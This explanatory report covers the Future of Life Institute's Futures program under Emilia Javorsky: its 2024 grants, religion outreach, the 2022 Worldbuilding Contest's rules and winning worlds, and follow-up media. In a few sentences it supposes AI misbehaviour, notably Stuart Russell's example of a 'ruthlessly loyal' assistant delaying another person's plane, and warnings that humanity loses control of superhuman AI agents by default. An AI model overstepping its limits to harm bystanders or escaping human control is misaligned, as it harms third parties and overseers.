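# Emilia Javorsky and the Future of Life Institute's work on positive AI futures

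## What is the Futures program, and what does Emilia Javorsky do in it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Max Tegmark chairs it, Anthony Aguirre is its chief executive, and it has a little over 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. FLI (2024) says it is best known for its 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Its Futures program instead tries to work out what a good future with AI would look like and what it would take to get there. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist, leads the program's team of four.

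FLI has used more than one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2022 contest, it defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (William Jones, 2024) defines it as a system that outperforms human experts at non-physical tasks across a wide range of domains, including the task of learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields. Worldbuilding, a term from fiction, means constructing a detailed, internally consistent imaginary world. FLI uses it to imagine possible futures of the real world.

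Javorsky's background is in medicine. She studied at Columbia and Boston University, earned her medical degree at the University of Massachusetts and did postdoctoral research at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to Long Now Boston's *Emilia Javorsky*, a short speaker's biography. She also co-founded a skin health company that was acquired in 2020. The Future of Life Institute's profile on its website, *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH*, also lists several patents and a continuing role as scientist and mentor at the Wyss Institute, a bioengineering center at Harvard.

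Her earlier work at FLI was about weapons. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (William Jones, 2022) lists her as Director of Autonomous Weapons advocacy. Among these weapons, FLI worries most about those that leave the decision to kill entirely to an algorithm, and it campaigned for laws to stop them. The same newsletter welcomed the Dutch government's decision to back a ban on fully autonomous weapons while keeping partly autonomous ones, such as missile defenses that must react faster than a person can. As part of the campaign, FLI also made two short fictional films about a world in which such weapons have spread, which together have more than 75 million views according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our work* page. In June 2022, shortly before her own work shifted toward positive futures, Javorsky and Aguirre attended a panel event for screenwriters titled "From Slaughterbots to Utopias".

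The Worldbuilding Contest, FLI's best-known attempt at picturing good futures, predates Javorsky's Futures program. FLI announced the winners in that same June 2022 newsletter, when Javorsky still held the weapons title, and the program started only in 2023. Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova presented the contest to the public. The Futures program took up the contest's idea, and Yelizarova now works on its team.

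### The method and the team

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Futures* page, the staff first use storytelling, worldbuilding, scenario planning, research and forecasting to explore possible futures and find workable routes to them. They then try to identify the policies, decisions and institutions that a given route would need, and how to deliver them. For example, if a writer imagined a 2045 in which no single company controls the most powerful AI, the staff would then ask which law or public body had prevented such control, and who would have to create it.

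The program's storytelling work is easy to find, but its policy work is harder to identify. FLI's description does not trace any policy back to a particular story. The closest match is a set of grants for designing global institutions, which did not start from stories.

FLI divides the work into four strands. The first funds and promotes positive visions of the future, and the podcast and screenwriting projects that followed the contest fit best there. The second brings in traditional religions. The third deals with AI's effect on the distribution of power, and FLI also announced a $4 million grants program on that subject in its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* The fourth covers resilience, meaning tools and institutions that would keep a society stable through rapid change. FLI's archive dates the resilience project to May 2025, and its published description is the vaguest of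 the four.

Javorsky directs the program, Yelizarova is Special Projects Lead, Jones is an associate who runs most of the religious work, and Brian J. A. Boyd is the U.S. Faith Liaison. Long Now Boston lists Javorsky as Director of Grants & Multistakeholder Engagements, but its page is undated, so it is unclear whether she held that post before her current one or alongside it. She also speaks for the program in public. The Foresight Institute's *The Future of AI, Bioengineering, and Human Empathy* summarizes an interview in which she argued for positive stories about technology complementing human connection instead of replacing it, and for regulation that many different groups help shape.

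### The 2024 grants

In February 2024 the program opened two calls for research proposals. Jones explained the calls by writing that researchers had studied the harms of AI at length, while discussion of its benefits stayed ambiguous. Companies said AI would cure diseases or solve climate change, and those promises helped drive a race towards ever more powerful systems, although it was unclear what kind of AI the benefits required.

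For the first call, applicants picked a target from one of the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals on poverty, health, energy or climate. They had to analyze AI's effect on that target so far and then project whether AI would speed up progress, slow it down or prove irrelevant by 2030. Including "irrelevant" was a good choice, since a funder who wanted optimistic forecasts could easily have left it out.

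The second call was for designs of global institutions to govern AGI. Jones described three worlds that might be stable: one with no AGI projects, one with a single global project, and one with several projects under monitoring. By stable he meant that careful risk assessment, rather than competition between companies, would set the pace of development. Applicants had to design a mechanism that could maintain at least one of these worlds and explain how it would limit the risks and spread the benefits. Jones's stated motive was that without a clear account of how trustworthy governance of AGI could work, people will assume by default that it can't.

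The calls drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute announced 16 grants of $15,000 each, $240,000 in all, under the heading "problem-solving AI". Ten of the grants fit that heading. For example, Patrick Owoche of Kibabii University in Kenya worked on AI's role in maternal healthcare and maternal mortality, Surekha Tetali of Mahindra University in India worked on AI for coping with heat, and Marko Grobelnik in Slovenia proposed an AI-driven observatory to fight poverty. The other six grants funded institutional designs. Haydn Belfield at Cambridge proposed an international AI agency and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. José Villalobos Ruiz of the Institute for Law & AI worked on a treaty to prohibit misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want.

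These are small grants, and they paid for research papers and designs. Nobody was going to build a working health system on $15,000.

In the announcement, Javorsky said that AI's benefits in healthcare, education and clean energy "could largely already be realized by developing systems to address specific issues". This is close to the question that the ten development grantees were about to study, and five months earlier Jones had described the answer as unclear. She may well be right, but her statement was the premise of the grants rather than a finding from them.

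### The religion project

FLI wants to involve religions so that their followers have a say in decisions about AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, about 84% of the world's population subscribes to a traditional religion, but religious views hardly feature in strategic decisions about AI. So FLI publishes essays by religious thinkers on what a good future with AI would be, and it hosts or joins meetings of religious leaders.

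In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, the essayist David Zvi Kalman (2024) pointed out that a faith adds very little by merely opposing the use of AI to exploit the weak, because everyone already agrees. He looked instead for points where his own tradition might offer something that others would not, which is a useful test for the other essays.

The one he found is about personhood. On Kalman's reading of Jewish thought, biological humans have infinite value, but value also depends on what people perceive as human, which leaves room for degrees of personhood in borderline cases. He thinks we should seriously consider giving some degree of personhood to machines that present themselves as people. His aim is to protect humans. If an AI can do everything a person does, people may start to value the person less, and he would rather raise the machine's status. He admits that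 someone could use the same reasoning to dehumanize people with disabilities, so he also keeps biology in the account. He asks developers to take extreme care, because making humanlike software has something in common with creating human life. He also expects AI to join the scrolls and bound books in the Jewish study hall, without replacing the practice of reading hard texts in the original with a partner.

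In *The Future and the Artificial*, Yaqub Chaudhary (2024) argues that in a good future, individuals and whole communities could refuse AI in their institutions, services and infrastructure without being worse off for it. He is suspicious even of the assignment, because asking for a positive future with AI tacitly accepts that AI is inevitable. He draws on two stories from the Qur'an. In one, Pharaoh's sorcerers make ropes and staffs look like living snakes, an illusion that helps keep a tyrant in power. Chaudhary says AI engineers also make lifeless things seem alive, while the computing infrastructure and human labor behind the effect go unseen. In the other, a man persuades the people to melt down their gold heirlooms into a calf, which they then worship. Chaudhary sees a parallel in companies that melt down human culture into training data. He believes that life belongs to God and that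 blurring the line between living and lifeless is part of the deception. This view seems hard to reconcile with Kalman's position on machine personhood.

Chinmay Pandya (2024), in *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, asks for a future in which AI improves human welfare, protects the environment and helps people grow spiritually. Much of the essay is familiar (better healthcare and farming, less bias, more privacy) and would probably not pass Kalman's test. The distinctive part is about purpose. Pandya, a former psychiatrist who helps lead a large Hindu movement, ties spiritual growth and karmic responsibility to free will. His greatest worry is a world in which algorithms control everything and people don't know whether their existence matters. On that view, even a benevolent system that made all our decisions would take away something we need.

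Each essay gives one thinker's view, and Kalman explicitly says that his does not define a Jewish position. There are also Catholic and Buddhist essays. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, Brian Patrick Green (2024) connects the project to the program's storytelling. He calls utopias a lost art form, traces them to the Catholic saint Thomas More, and approves of FLI's attempt to revive the genre.

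The meetings have been more practical. In Abuja in November 2024, leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim body Jama'atu Nasril Islam agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in setting Nigeria's direction on AI, and two national newspapers covered their communiqué. In July 2025, Jones led sessions in Nairobi for 25 African bishops and archbishops. That September, Tegmark took part in a Vatican workshop that produced an appeal to Pope Leo XIV for moral red lines, including a ban on developing superintelligence. Jones and Tegmark appear repeatedly in FLI's list of these events, but Javorsky does not appear in it, so Jones seems to deserve most of the credit for this work.

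Boyd, a moral theologian, does the American side of the work. He described it to Charles Camosy, in *One theologian’s work on a Catholic approach to AI*, as listening to religious communities, learning from them and serving as a resource. Most weeks he flies to meet groups such as Evangelicals in California or Episcopalians in North Carolina, and asks what worries them about AI and what they hope for. He also works with academics and clergy to put into words what the different groups have in common.

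The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, with a deadline in February 2026, also offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Every applicant had to name red lines, uses of AI that their tradition would find unacceptable. Groups could choose their own red lines, but FLI also referred them to its position on AI "to assess alignment", and said it wanted futures in which advanced AI benefits everyone as a tool. A group that shared Kalman's view of machine personhood would have had difficulty reconciling its application with that position. FLI funded 16 projects, about two thirds of them Christian. Their publications will show what some believers want, but FLI had already filtered the pool for broad agreement with its own views.

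### Changes in 2026

Religion has become the most visible part of the program. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) currently illustrates Futures on its home page with a photograph of Tegmark and the Pope. FLI's archive dates Boyd's staff profile to March 2026. In June the religion team held a gathering in Washington about *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on AI. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes it as a small meeting of computer scientists, policy specialists and leaders from several faiths. Vish and Khan are not fully independent of FLI, which funds a separate project on religion and AI at their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

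Futures has also moved closer to FLI's campaigning. The archive of the program's output, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Area* page, gained an essay on AI and cancer in March, and it now also includes a declaration from a January meeting in New Orleans and the Pro-Human Assembly. The declaration's signatories reject what the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decisions. The Assembly, which FLI files under both Communications and Futures, is a one-day event in Washington for more than 650 leaders and advocates. Both try to build a coalition around a picture of the future, and neither has much to do with worldbuilding.

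It is hard to tell from FLI's grants how much it spends on the program. The $240,000 in grants from 2024 clearly belongs to Futures, but FLI ran the religious grants through its Outreach program, and grant totals leave out salaries, events and commissioned media. For comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026) puts the budget of a single advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, at up to $8 million.

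## How did the 2022 Worldbuilding Contest work, and what futures won?

The contest grew out of the Augmented Intelligence Summit, a four-day meeting that FLI held in Scotts Valley, California, in March 2019. Aguirre, one of the organizers, remembers 40 or 50 people attending. They spent much of the time imagining themselves in a fictional version of the year 2045. According to FLI's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* page, small groups invented a character and described that person's day, designed systems such as healthcare and education for that world, and then formed red and blue teams to attack and defend it.

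The contest drew on an earlier scenario, set out in the Future of Life Institute's briefing document *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019). In that scenario, AGI exists, and very powerful AI systems under human control keep the peace in American, European and Chinese spheres of influence and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. These systems are themselves superintelligences by the document's definition, although the institute now campaigns against building superintelligence. AI companies pay part of their very large profits into a trust in which every person on Earth holds one share. Nearly everyone has a "fiduciary" AI assistant, which must by law act in its owner's interest, as a lawyer or financial adviser must. The assistant would refuse to help with an obvious crime and would try to dissuade its owner, but it would not report them.

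That assistant is the summit's best-documented result. In the Future of Life Institute's 2022 podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest*, Aguirre said the idea came out of the summit's worldbuilding and led to two published papers. He doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought along those lines without the worldbuilding.

One of the two is almost certainly *AI loyalty* (2020), by Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, since Gaia Dempsey also helped organize the summit. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimizes conflicts of interest, discloses any that remain, and puts the user first. A shopping assistant that quietly favors its maker's products would fail this standard. They think disclosure alone isn't enough, because companies would bury it in terms of use that nobody reads. They also answer an objection from the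 computer scientist Stuart Russell, who spoke at the summit. If a user accidentally double-booked a dinner with his wife and one with the secretary-general, a ruthlessly loyal assistant might delay the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a properly loyal assistant would give other people the weight that its user gives them, within some hard ethical limits. They concede that this does little about users who are themselves unscrupulous. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on designing conversational AI as a fiduciary, cites *AI loyalty*.

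The briefing document already fully defines the assistant, so the organizers probably thought of it while building the world, before the participants began their exercises.

### Goals and rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the contest on January 1, 2022, and listed four goals for it on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. FLI wanted people to think about the future in more positive terms. It also wanted ideas for its policy work and for projects to run or fund, and it said that several of its policy initiatives at the time had started at the 2019 summit. It hoped to meet possible collaborators from outside its usual network, especially creative people. Finally, it wanted better messages, because it believed that warnings work best when paired with something to hope for.

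Every entry had to accept seven ground rules:

1. It is 2045.
2. AGI has been around for five years or more.
3. Technology is moving fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
4. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
6. The world has had its problems, but no major war or other global catastrophe.
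7. Life is not dystopian, and the outlook is good.

These are close to the assumptions of the 2019 summit. Aguirre admitted in the podcast that a technology as powerful as AGI is in some tension with a world that still looks so much like ours. He saw resolving that tension as part of the entrants' job, which meant working out how people had kept control of AGI and which institutions had made that possible.

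Each entry had four parts, which FLI wanted to fit together. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one data point for each year. FLI accepted shorter timelines at a disadvantage and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years. The second part was a pair of short stories, each about one person's day in 2045. The third was a set of 14 questions, most with a limit of 250 words. Some were about AI governance, such as how the world had avoided an AGI arms race, or whether one AI system was much more powerful than all the others. Others covered life expectancy among the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, which human rights had got worse in the United States, and how people were finding fulfillment. The last part was an original piece of art, music or video.

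The question about rights was a good one because teams that wanted to describe a uniformly happy world had to say who had lost something.

Each team had to produce fiction, policy analysis and artwork. Entries closed on April 15, and the *Worldbuilding competition* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. Judges chose 20 finalists, FLI published their worlds online, and the public had a month to comment before the judges settled the ranking.

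### The prize money

FLI advertised up to $100,000 in prizes, but the prizes it listed total at most $70,000. The winner would get $20,000, two runners-up $10,000 each, five third-place entries $2,000 each, and ten fourth-place entries $1,000 each, which makes $60,000. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of $2,000.

The rest of the prize money was for larger teams, which FLI paid more because it wanted people to work together and splitting a fixed prize would have discouraged that. In Aguirre's example, a team of five would get double the prize. If it won first place, it would receive $40,000, or $8,000 each, compared with $4,000 each without the bonus and $20,000 for someone who entered alone.

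IEEE Spectrum's article on the finalists, *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), gave the purse as up to $140,000. Neither FLI nor the magazine explained the figure, but it is exactly double $70,000, so it is probably the total if every prize, including the extras, went to a team large enough for doubling. The amount FLI actually paid would have depended on the size of the winning teams.

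### The winning worlds

First prize went to "To Light" by Mako Yass, a self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland with a background in programming. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), part of a podcast series about the winners, describes Yass's world, where by 2045 an AI-designed medicine has ended most disease and greatly extended life. Dove-shaped drones hand it out for free. Some people upload their minds, and others move into space and build enormous structures around the sun. In this world, openness keeps AGI safe. AI developers agree to an inspection process, and tests reveal what a system really intends and expects before anyone releases it. Countries cooperate and invest heavily in avoiding catastrophe, and every person holds a share of the world's resources, so wealth is almost perfectly equal.

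"Core Central", one of two worlds that tied for second place, came from seven Cambridge academics, five of whom worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER announced the prize in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Their world relies on a single central AGI system for governance and eventually moves beyond nation states, according to the team's episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*. Having only one AGI that matters removes the problem of rival AGIs, but it also makes the world depend heavily on that system being right.

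In the other second-place world, "Peace Through Prophecy", governments adopt prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and liquid democracy, where voters can vote directly or lend their vote to someone they trust. These reforms, along with AI research tools, help governments make wiser decisions. Other countries copy the reforms to avoid falling behind economically. The more capable governments then recognize the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely. Jackson Wagner, one of its creators, summarized this world in an EA Forum guide to the finalists.

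"Hall of Mirrors", a third-place world, is the least cheerful of these worlds, and its problems are the easiest to recognize. The one true AGI stays in strict quarantine while narrower AI remakes everyday life. People live in separate bubbles of perception and struggle to agree on what is real, and most couldn't tell a human stranger from an artificial one online.

A team of finalists from Nairobi (Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande) instead imagined more than 1,000 AGIs. These are digital copies of the structure of the human brain, and people raise them with constant, kind attention, as they would a baby. The team expected such AGIs to share human moral understanding and to see for themselves why harming people is wrong. This safety plan depends on the AGIs turning out better than humans do, since plenty of people with loving parents turn out badly. In this future, many humans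 belong to "digital nations", which AGIs organize and anyone can join from anywhere.

Rebecca Rapple, another finalist, imagined a world in which humans do not directly control AGI. Her AGI, TAI, connects directly to nearly every human brain and runs the main currency, which people earn by doing good. People trust TAI, who has declared that she loves every soul. The first question FLI set for entrants was how AGI had stayed "safe and controlled". Rapple's entry has no real answer about control, and TAI's declaration doesn't show that she is safe, since a dangerous AI could say the same thing.

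The judges seem to have read the fourth ground rule generously. "Core Central" took second prize even though its world moves beyond nation states, which is hard to reconcile with a steady balance between the US, the EU and China unless the move comes very late.

Wagner's guide came out before the results and recommended four entries by number. His descriptions match "To Light", "Core Central", "Hall of Mirrors" and his own world, and all four finished among the top eight. The guide encouraged readers to send public feedback, which counted towards the ranking, so the guide may have helped these entries a little. It is at least as likely that Wagner and the judges liked the same things.

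### Could any entry have been plausible?

Some readers of the launch post thought the contest was flawed from the start. FLI wanted plausible worlds, but one commenter replied that the ground rules made this impossible. The commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by change so fast that nothing familiar would survive. On that view, AI could not still be spreading through the economy sector by sector five years after AGI arrived. The commenter thought a stable balance of power was just as unlikely, because whoever led in AI would probably pull far ahead. Another reader worried that stories set in the contest's world would teach people false assumptions.

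One of the organizers, who accepted some responsibility for the rules, defended them. The organizer said FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, so it added AGI and kept much of the rest of the world the same. The organizer also said that a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb from AGI to superintelligence, was not certain. Pooled forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance that the climb would take more than 60 months at about 20%. Later contests, the organizer added, could try more radical assumptions.

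A commenter called Rohin offered a different solution. AGI has no agreed definition, so an entrant could apply the word to the technology that exists seven years before everything changes beyond recognition, and set the story two years before that point. A later reply illustrated the idea with a common definition of slow takeoff, in which the economy doubles over eight years (growth of about 9% a year) before it ever doubles in two. If AGI arrives halfway through the eight years, four years remain before the two-year doubling begins. That puts at least six years between AGI and the really explosive growth, and the rules required only five.

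This answer is good on the timing but weaker on the politics. The fiercest critic in the discussion, who posted as Czynski, replied that even an eight-year doubling would cause massive geopolitical disruption if AI was helping to improve itself. Nobody explained in detail why the balance between the US, the EU and China would survive that. The organizer also estimated the chance of the slow timeline at about one in five, and requiring that no power gets ahead lowers the odds further. So the ground rules describe a possible world, but probably not a likely one. This doesn't invalidate the contest, since FLI had said openly that worldbuilding isn't prediction, but anyone who wanted to base policy on the entries had to be careful.

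A commenter with the username kokotajlod argued that contestants could get to a good 2045 by quietly assuming that AI develops slowly or that making it safe is easy. The commenter called this playing on "easy mode" and compared it to writing optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have made the virus less infectious, the masks better and the public more obedient. A government that planned around those stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to hurt people but too weak to stop the disease. The commenter suggested that judges mark down entries that relied on such assumptions. Difficult plans were fine, as long as the good result came from what people did and not from luck.

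The organizer agreed and said FLI would consider changing the rules to emphasize this. In a note added to the post on January 21, FLI said the ground rules were meant to make entrants focus on how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power.

The finalists partly support this worry. After reaching the final, Wagner returned to the discussion and admitted that his story made the adoption of prediction markets look effortless, when it was a long shot. He also noticed that many contestants did not seem to realize that aligning AI with human goals is difficult. In "Hall of Mirrors", AI is slow partly because computing is expensive, a condition nobody can count on. "To Light" does better because its safety comes from inspections that people have to agree on and carry out, though it is unclear whether tests could expose the intentions of a system smarter than its examiners.

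### Did FLI get what it wanted?

FLI's first goal was to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms. The contest got 352 people to try, and Rapple told IEEE Spectrum that building her world had been uplifting. But people who enter such a contest are probably already more hopeful than most, and nobody appears to have checked whether their outlook changed. The mood was mixed even among the finalists, and Wagner was surprised by how pessimistic many of the entries were, mostly about giant corporations and the climate.

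The contest had uneven results in finding new collaborators. Yass, Rapple and the Nairobi team look like the sort of people FLI had hoped to find, but the Cambridge team does not. Its members worked at established centers for the study of AI and existential risk, and a CSER researcher, Shahar Avin, had already run a session at the 2019 summit. FLI interviewed the creators of eight winning worlds for its podcast, but there is little sign of longer collaborations with them.

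FLI did more about its messaging. Besides the podcast, it backed a contest for television scripts set in hopeful futures, which Jones called "very much a follow-up initiative", and a year later it had a program for positive futures. It is harder to say what the winning worlds contributed, because FLI already wanted more hopeful stories when it launched the Worldbuilding Contest.

The contest made the least visible progress on its policy goal. Yelizarova, who managed the contest, had told IEEE Spectrum that new institutions in the entries "can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world". There is no public record of FLI taking up a policy from any of the entries. On its competition page, FLI still hopes the worlds will inspire real initiatives but doesn't name one. When the podcast came out, FLI told listeners that it was not endorsing any one idea. The 2019 summit, by contrast,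 produced a paper with Aguirre's name on it, though a contest entry may have influenced someone at FLI without leaving a trace.

The difference may be due to who came up with the ideas. In 2019 Aguirre and Dempsey helped build the world, became interested in one piece of it and spent the following year working out what it would mean in practice. In 2022 the contestants came up with the ideas, and FLI planned mostly to tell their stories after awarding the prizes.

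## What stories and media followed, and do they change minds?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tells stories about the future because it thinks they affect what people believe about technology and, eventually, what people build. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, an overview of FLI's storytelling projects, sets out this theory. FLI argues that many stories warn of dystopia but very few describe a future anyone would want. It accepts that the warnings are useful, but thinks people also need a hopeful picture to guide them, and that such a picture can give them the determination to overcome obstacles.

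There is also a psychological argument for this. When a danger is vivid, people tend to react to its possibility and lose sight of its probability. Someone who has watched a dozen films about murderous machines can picture an AI catastrophe in detail, but may have no comparable picture of AI going well.

FLI's main example is *Star Trek*, which showed a united humanity exploring space. FLI credits stories like it with prompting real innovation and changing how society sees technology. Many engineers say they grew up watching the show, but children who already liked machines were probably more likely to watch it, so we can't tell from their accounts how much it changed them. *Star Trek* was also a network television series that people watched for fun, whereas FLI still has to find an audience for its stories.

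### Hopeful television

FLI took the idea to people who already had an audience. Hollywood, Health & Society (HH&S) is a program at the University of Southern California that gives screenwriters free expert advice. In June 2022, Javorsky and Aguirre joined two television producers for an HH&S panel at a Los Angeles museum, "From Slaughterbots to Utopias". Naren Shankar was an executive producer of the space drama *The Expanse*, and Keith Eisner had won an award for an episode of *Madam Secretary* called "Killer Robots".

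*Slaughterbots to Utopias*, Hollywood, Health & Society's write-up of the evening, is almost entirely about slaughterbots and describes no utopia. It covers drones in Ukraine and a plan by Axon, the maker of the Taser, for armed drones that would stop school shooters. Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned over that plan. A screenwriter could quickly develop an episode from either subject.

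HH&S was already running a contest to fix that. For its Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, Hollywood, Health & Society (2022) asked writers for the pilot of a television series set between 2045 and 2100, in a future where people would want to live. Every script had to reflect racial equity, climate change, progress towards peace and a beneficial use of AI. Writers could otherwise tell any story that showed viewers how the world had got there. FLI and the Writers Guild of America East were partners, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid part of the cost. HH&S also pointed writers to the finalists of FLI's Worldbuilding Contest for inspiration.

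Close to 100 scripts came in. Television writers and producers read them first, then experts on the required themes scored them. In October, Hollywood, Health & Society named five finalists, whose scripts included a political thriller, a young adult drama and a half-hour comedy-drama. Each finalist got $7,500, a mentor and expert advice on revisions.

The following April, Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) announced that Oriana Schwindt had won the $20,000 grand prize for *Merryville*, a murder mystery set in a small Pennsylvania town that has been a model of peace and sustainability for 50 years. The murder gives the story the conflict that utopian stories usually lack. Schwindt called herself "an inveterate doomer and writer of dystopia" and said she had wanted the challenge of imagining something better. Her mentor was Neal Baer, a veteran producer who had worked on *ER*.

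There is no public sign that anyone has filmed *Merryville* or the other four scripts. The contest led a self-described doomer to write something hopeful, and some entrants may go on to write other hopeful work. But FLI's theory is about how stories affect the people who see them, and hardly anyone outside the contest has seen these.

### A podcast and some scenarios

FLI brought the winning worlds from 2022 to the public more directly through *Imagine a World*, an eight-episode podcast. It released the episodes between September 5 and October 17, 2023, although its project overview dates the series to 2024-2025. In each episode, Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of one world for about an hour. FLI asked listeners whether they would want to live in each world and, if not, what they would prefer.

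A few months after the Nairobi team came up with its digital nations, Tuvalu, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas, announced that it would go virtual. FLI told listeners that this showed how quickly a far-out idea can become reality. It does, but the team anticipated Tuvalu's decision rather than influencing it. The government had its own urgent reasons, and nothing suggests that it had heard of the contest.

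FLI's descriptions of the podcast give no audience figures. A play count from any single podcast host would not show the total audience either, since FLI also put the series on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube.

The next projects were for smaller and more specialized audiences. In February 2024, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, ran a two-day hackathon in San Francisco. Participants worked through scenarios in which AI soon transforms society and looked for institutions that could keep the change safe. In February 2025, Foresight followed with a course for people who wanted to design their own scenarios for 2035. It taught worldbuilding and backcasting, which is working backwards from a future you want to the steps that would produce it.

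In August 2025, Foresight published *AI Pathways*, two detailed scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the first, developers build Tool AI, powerful but controllable systems that help people with tasks and have little ability to act on their own. The scenario tests whether such tools could deliver most of the benefits people expect from AGI. The second describes "d/acc", short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which local communities and open networks drive progress, with an emphasis on technologies that protect people. For example, neighborhoods own solar and battery systems that earn money from the grid on ordinary days and can disconnect from it during a blackout. Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI scenario through interviews or feedback, and Javorsky did the same for d/acc.

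The scenarios were concrete enough for readers to check. One commenter on Foresight's launch post argued that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialize than juggle several careers at once, as they do in the d/acc scenario. Foresight also worked with Metaculus to turn milestones from both futures into forecasting questions, and offered $5,000 for the best comments on them. No other hopeful project in FLI's collection has had its plausibility tested so openly, and the 2022 contest would have benefited from similar testing.

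The commenter also questioned how popular Tool AI is. Petrini and Erkers had written that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred it, at least for the near term. But in the commenter's own survey of EA Forum readers, only one of 39 voted to ban AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. Someone from the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that would allow AGI to be built later, once society was better prepared. The commenter had asked about a permanent ban, so the two results are compatible. Support for Tool AI seems to depend heavily on whether people think it is temporary.

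*Tomorrow's AI*, also from August 2025, is a website for general readers with 13 illustrated scenarios that unfold as the reader scrolls. In some of them, advanced AI changes the world for the worse. FLI describes the scenarios as research-backed and asks readers to decide for themselves which paths humanity should take. The mix of good and bad futures is an improvement on the earlier projects because readers can compare them and ask what made the difference. That is hard to do with eight hours of podcasts about worlds that all turned out reasonably well.

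### From stories to a coalition

The Pro-Human Assembly was for a political audience. Before the event, Combs (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* that Democrats, Republicans, labor leaders and Hollywood actors would take part. The former adviser was Steve Bannon. FLI later called the assembly a "historic gathering" in its newsletter.

Sanders and Bannon were an unusual pairing on the same program, and a list of demands united them. Bannon had already endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, along with Susan Rice, a national security adviser under President Obama. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the declaration's 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious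 harms. The declaration starts with policies and contains almost no story, whereas the people behind the 2022 contest hoped that stories would eventually suggest policies.

### The warnings

FLI's most successful stories are still its frightening ones. *Slaughterbots* (2017) opens with an executive on stage, demonstrating a palm-sized drone that can recognize a person's face and fire an explosive into their skull. Swarms of these drones then kill politicians and students, and nobody can work out who sent them. A sequel followed in 2021. FLI counts 75 million views for the two films, which are the only stories in its collection known to have reached a mass audience.

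In 2024 the Future of Life Institute also ran Superintelligence Imagined, a contest for creative work to teach people about the dangers of superintelligence. It accepted any medium, from infographics to video games, and offered five prizes of $10,000 each. It drew over 180 entries, more than the Worldbuilding Contest had.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave artists warning about superintelligence better advice on persuasion than its partners gave those making hopeful work. The most important judging criterion for FLI's *Superintelligence Imagined* was whether a work would get the risks across to its intended audience. FLI suggested that entrants research that audience, test a prototype and use the feedback. It also linked to arguments against its own position so that artists could answer a skeptical viewer. Blue Sky's judges looked at the quality of the writing and the required themes,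 and HH&S did not ask writers to test anything on viewers.

Some of the hopeful and cautionary stories clash, although the two kinds can in principle help each other, as FLI argued when it launched the Worldbuilding Contest. In 2024, FLI told Superintelligence Imagined entrants that if we create agents more capable than humans in every way, we should expect to lose control of them by default. Two years earlier, it had required every worldbuilder to depict a pleasant world that included AGI, and it gave first prize to one where AI systems surpass humans and everyone thrives. Anyone who believed the 2024 warnings would have good reason to find that world naive. It might also leave readers who loved it wondering why FLI wants to stop superintelligence at all.

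The worlds' creators tried to explain how people had kept AGI safe, so their worlds don't flatly contradict the warnings. But Tool AI fits the warnings much better, because it offers medicine, energy and science without the kind of system the warnings are about. The same person can believe both. If FLI wants to pair its frightening and hopeful stories, Tool AI is the obvious match for Superintelligence Imagined.

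### What the experiments found

Stories in general do persuade people, though not by much. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled experiments on many topics and found that people who had read or watched a story moved towards its point of view. The correlations were around 0.2 for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behavior, which means the stories accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

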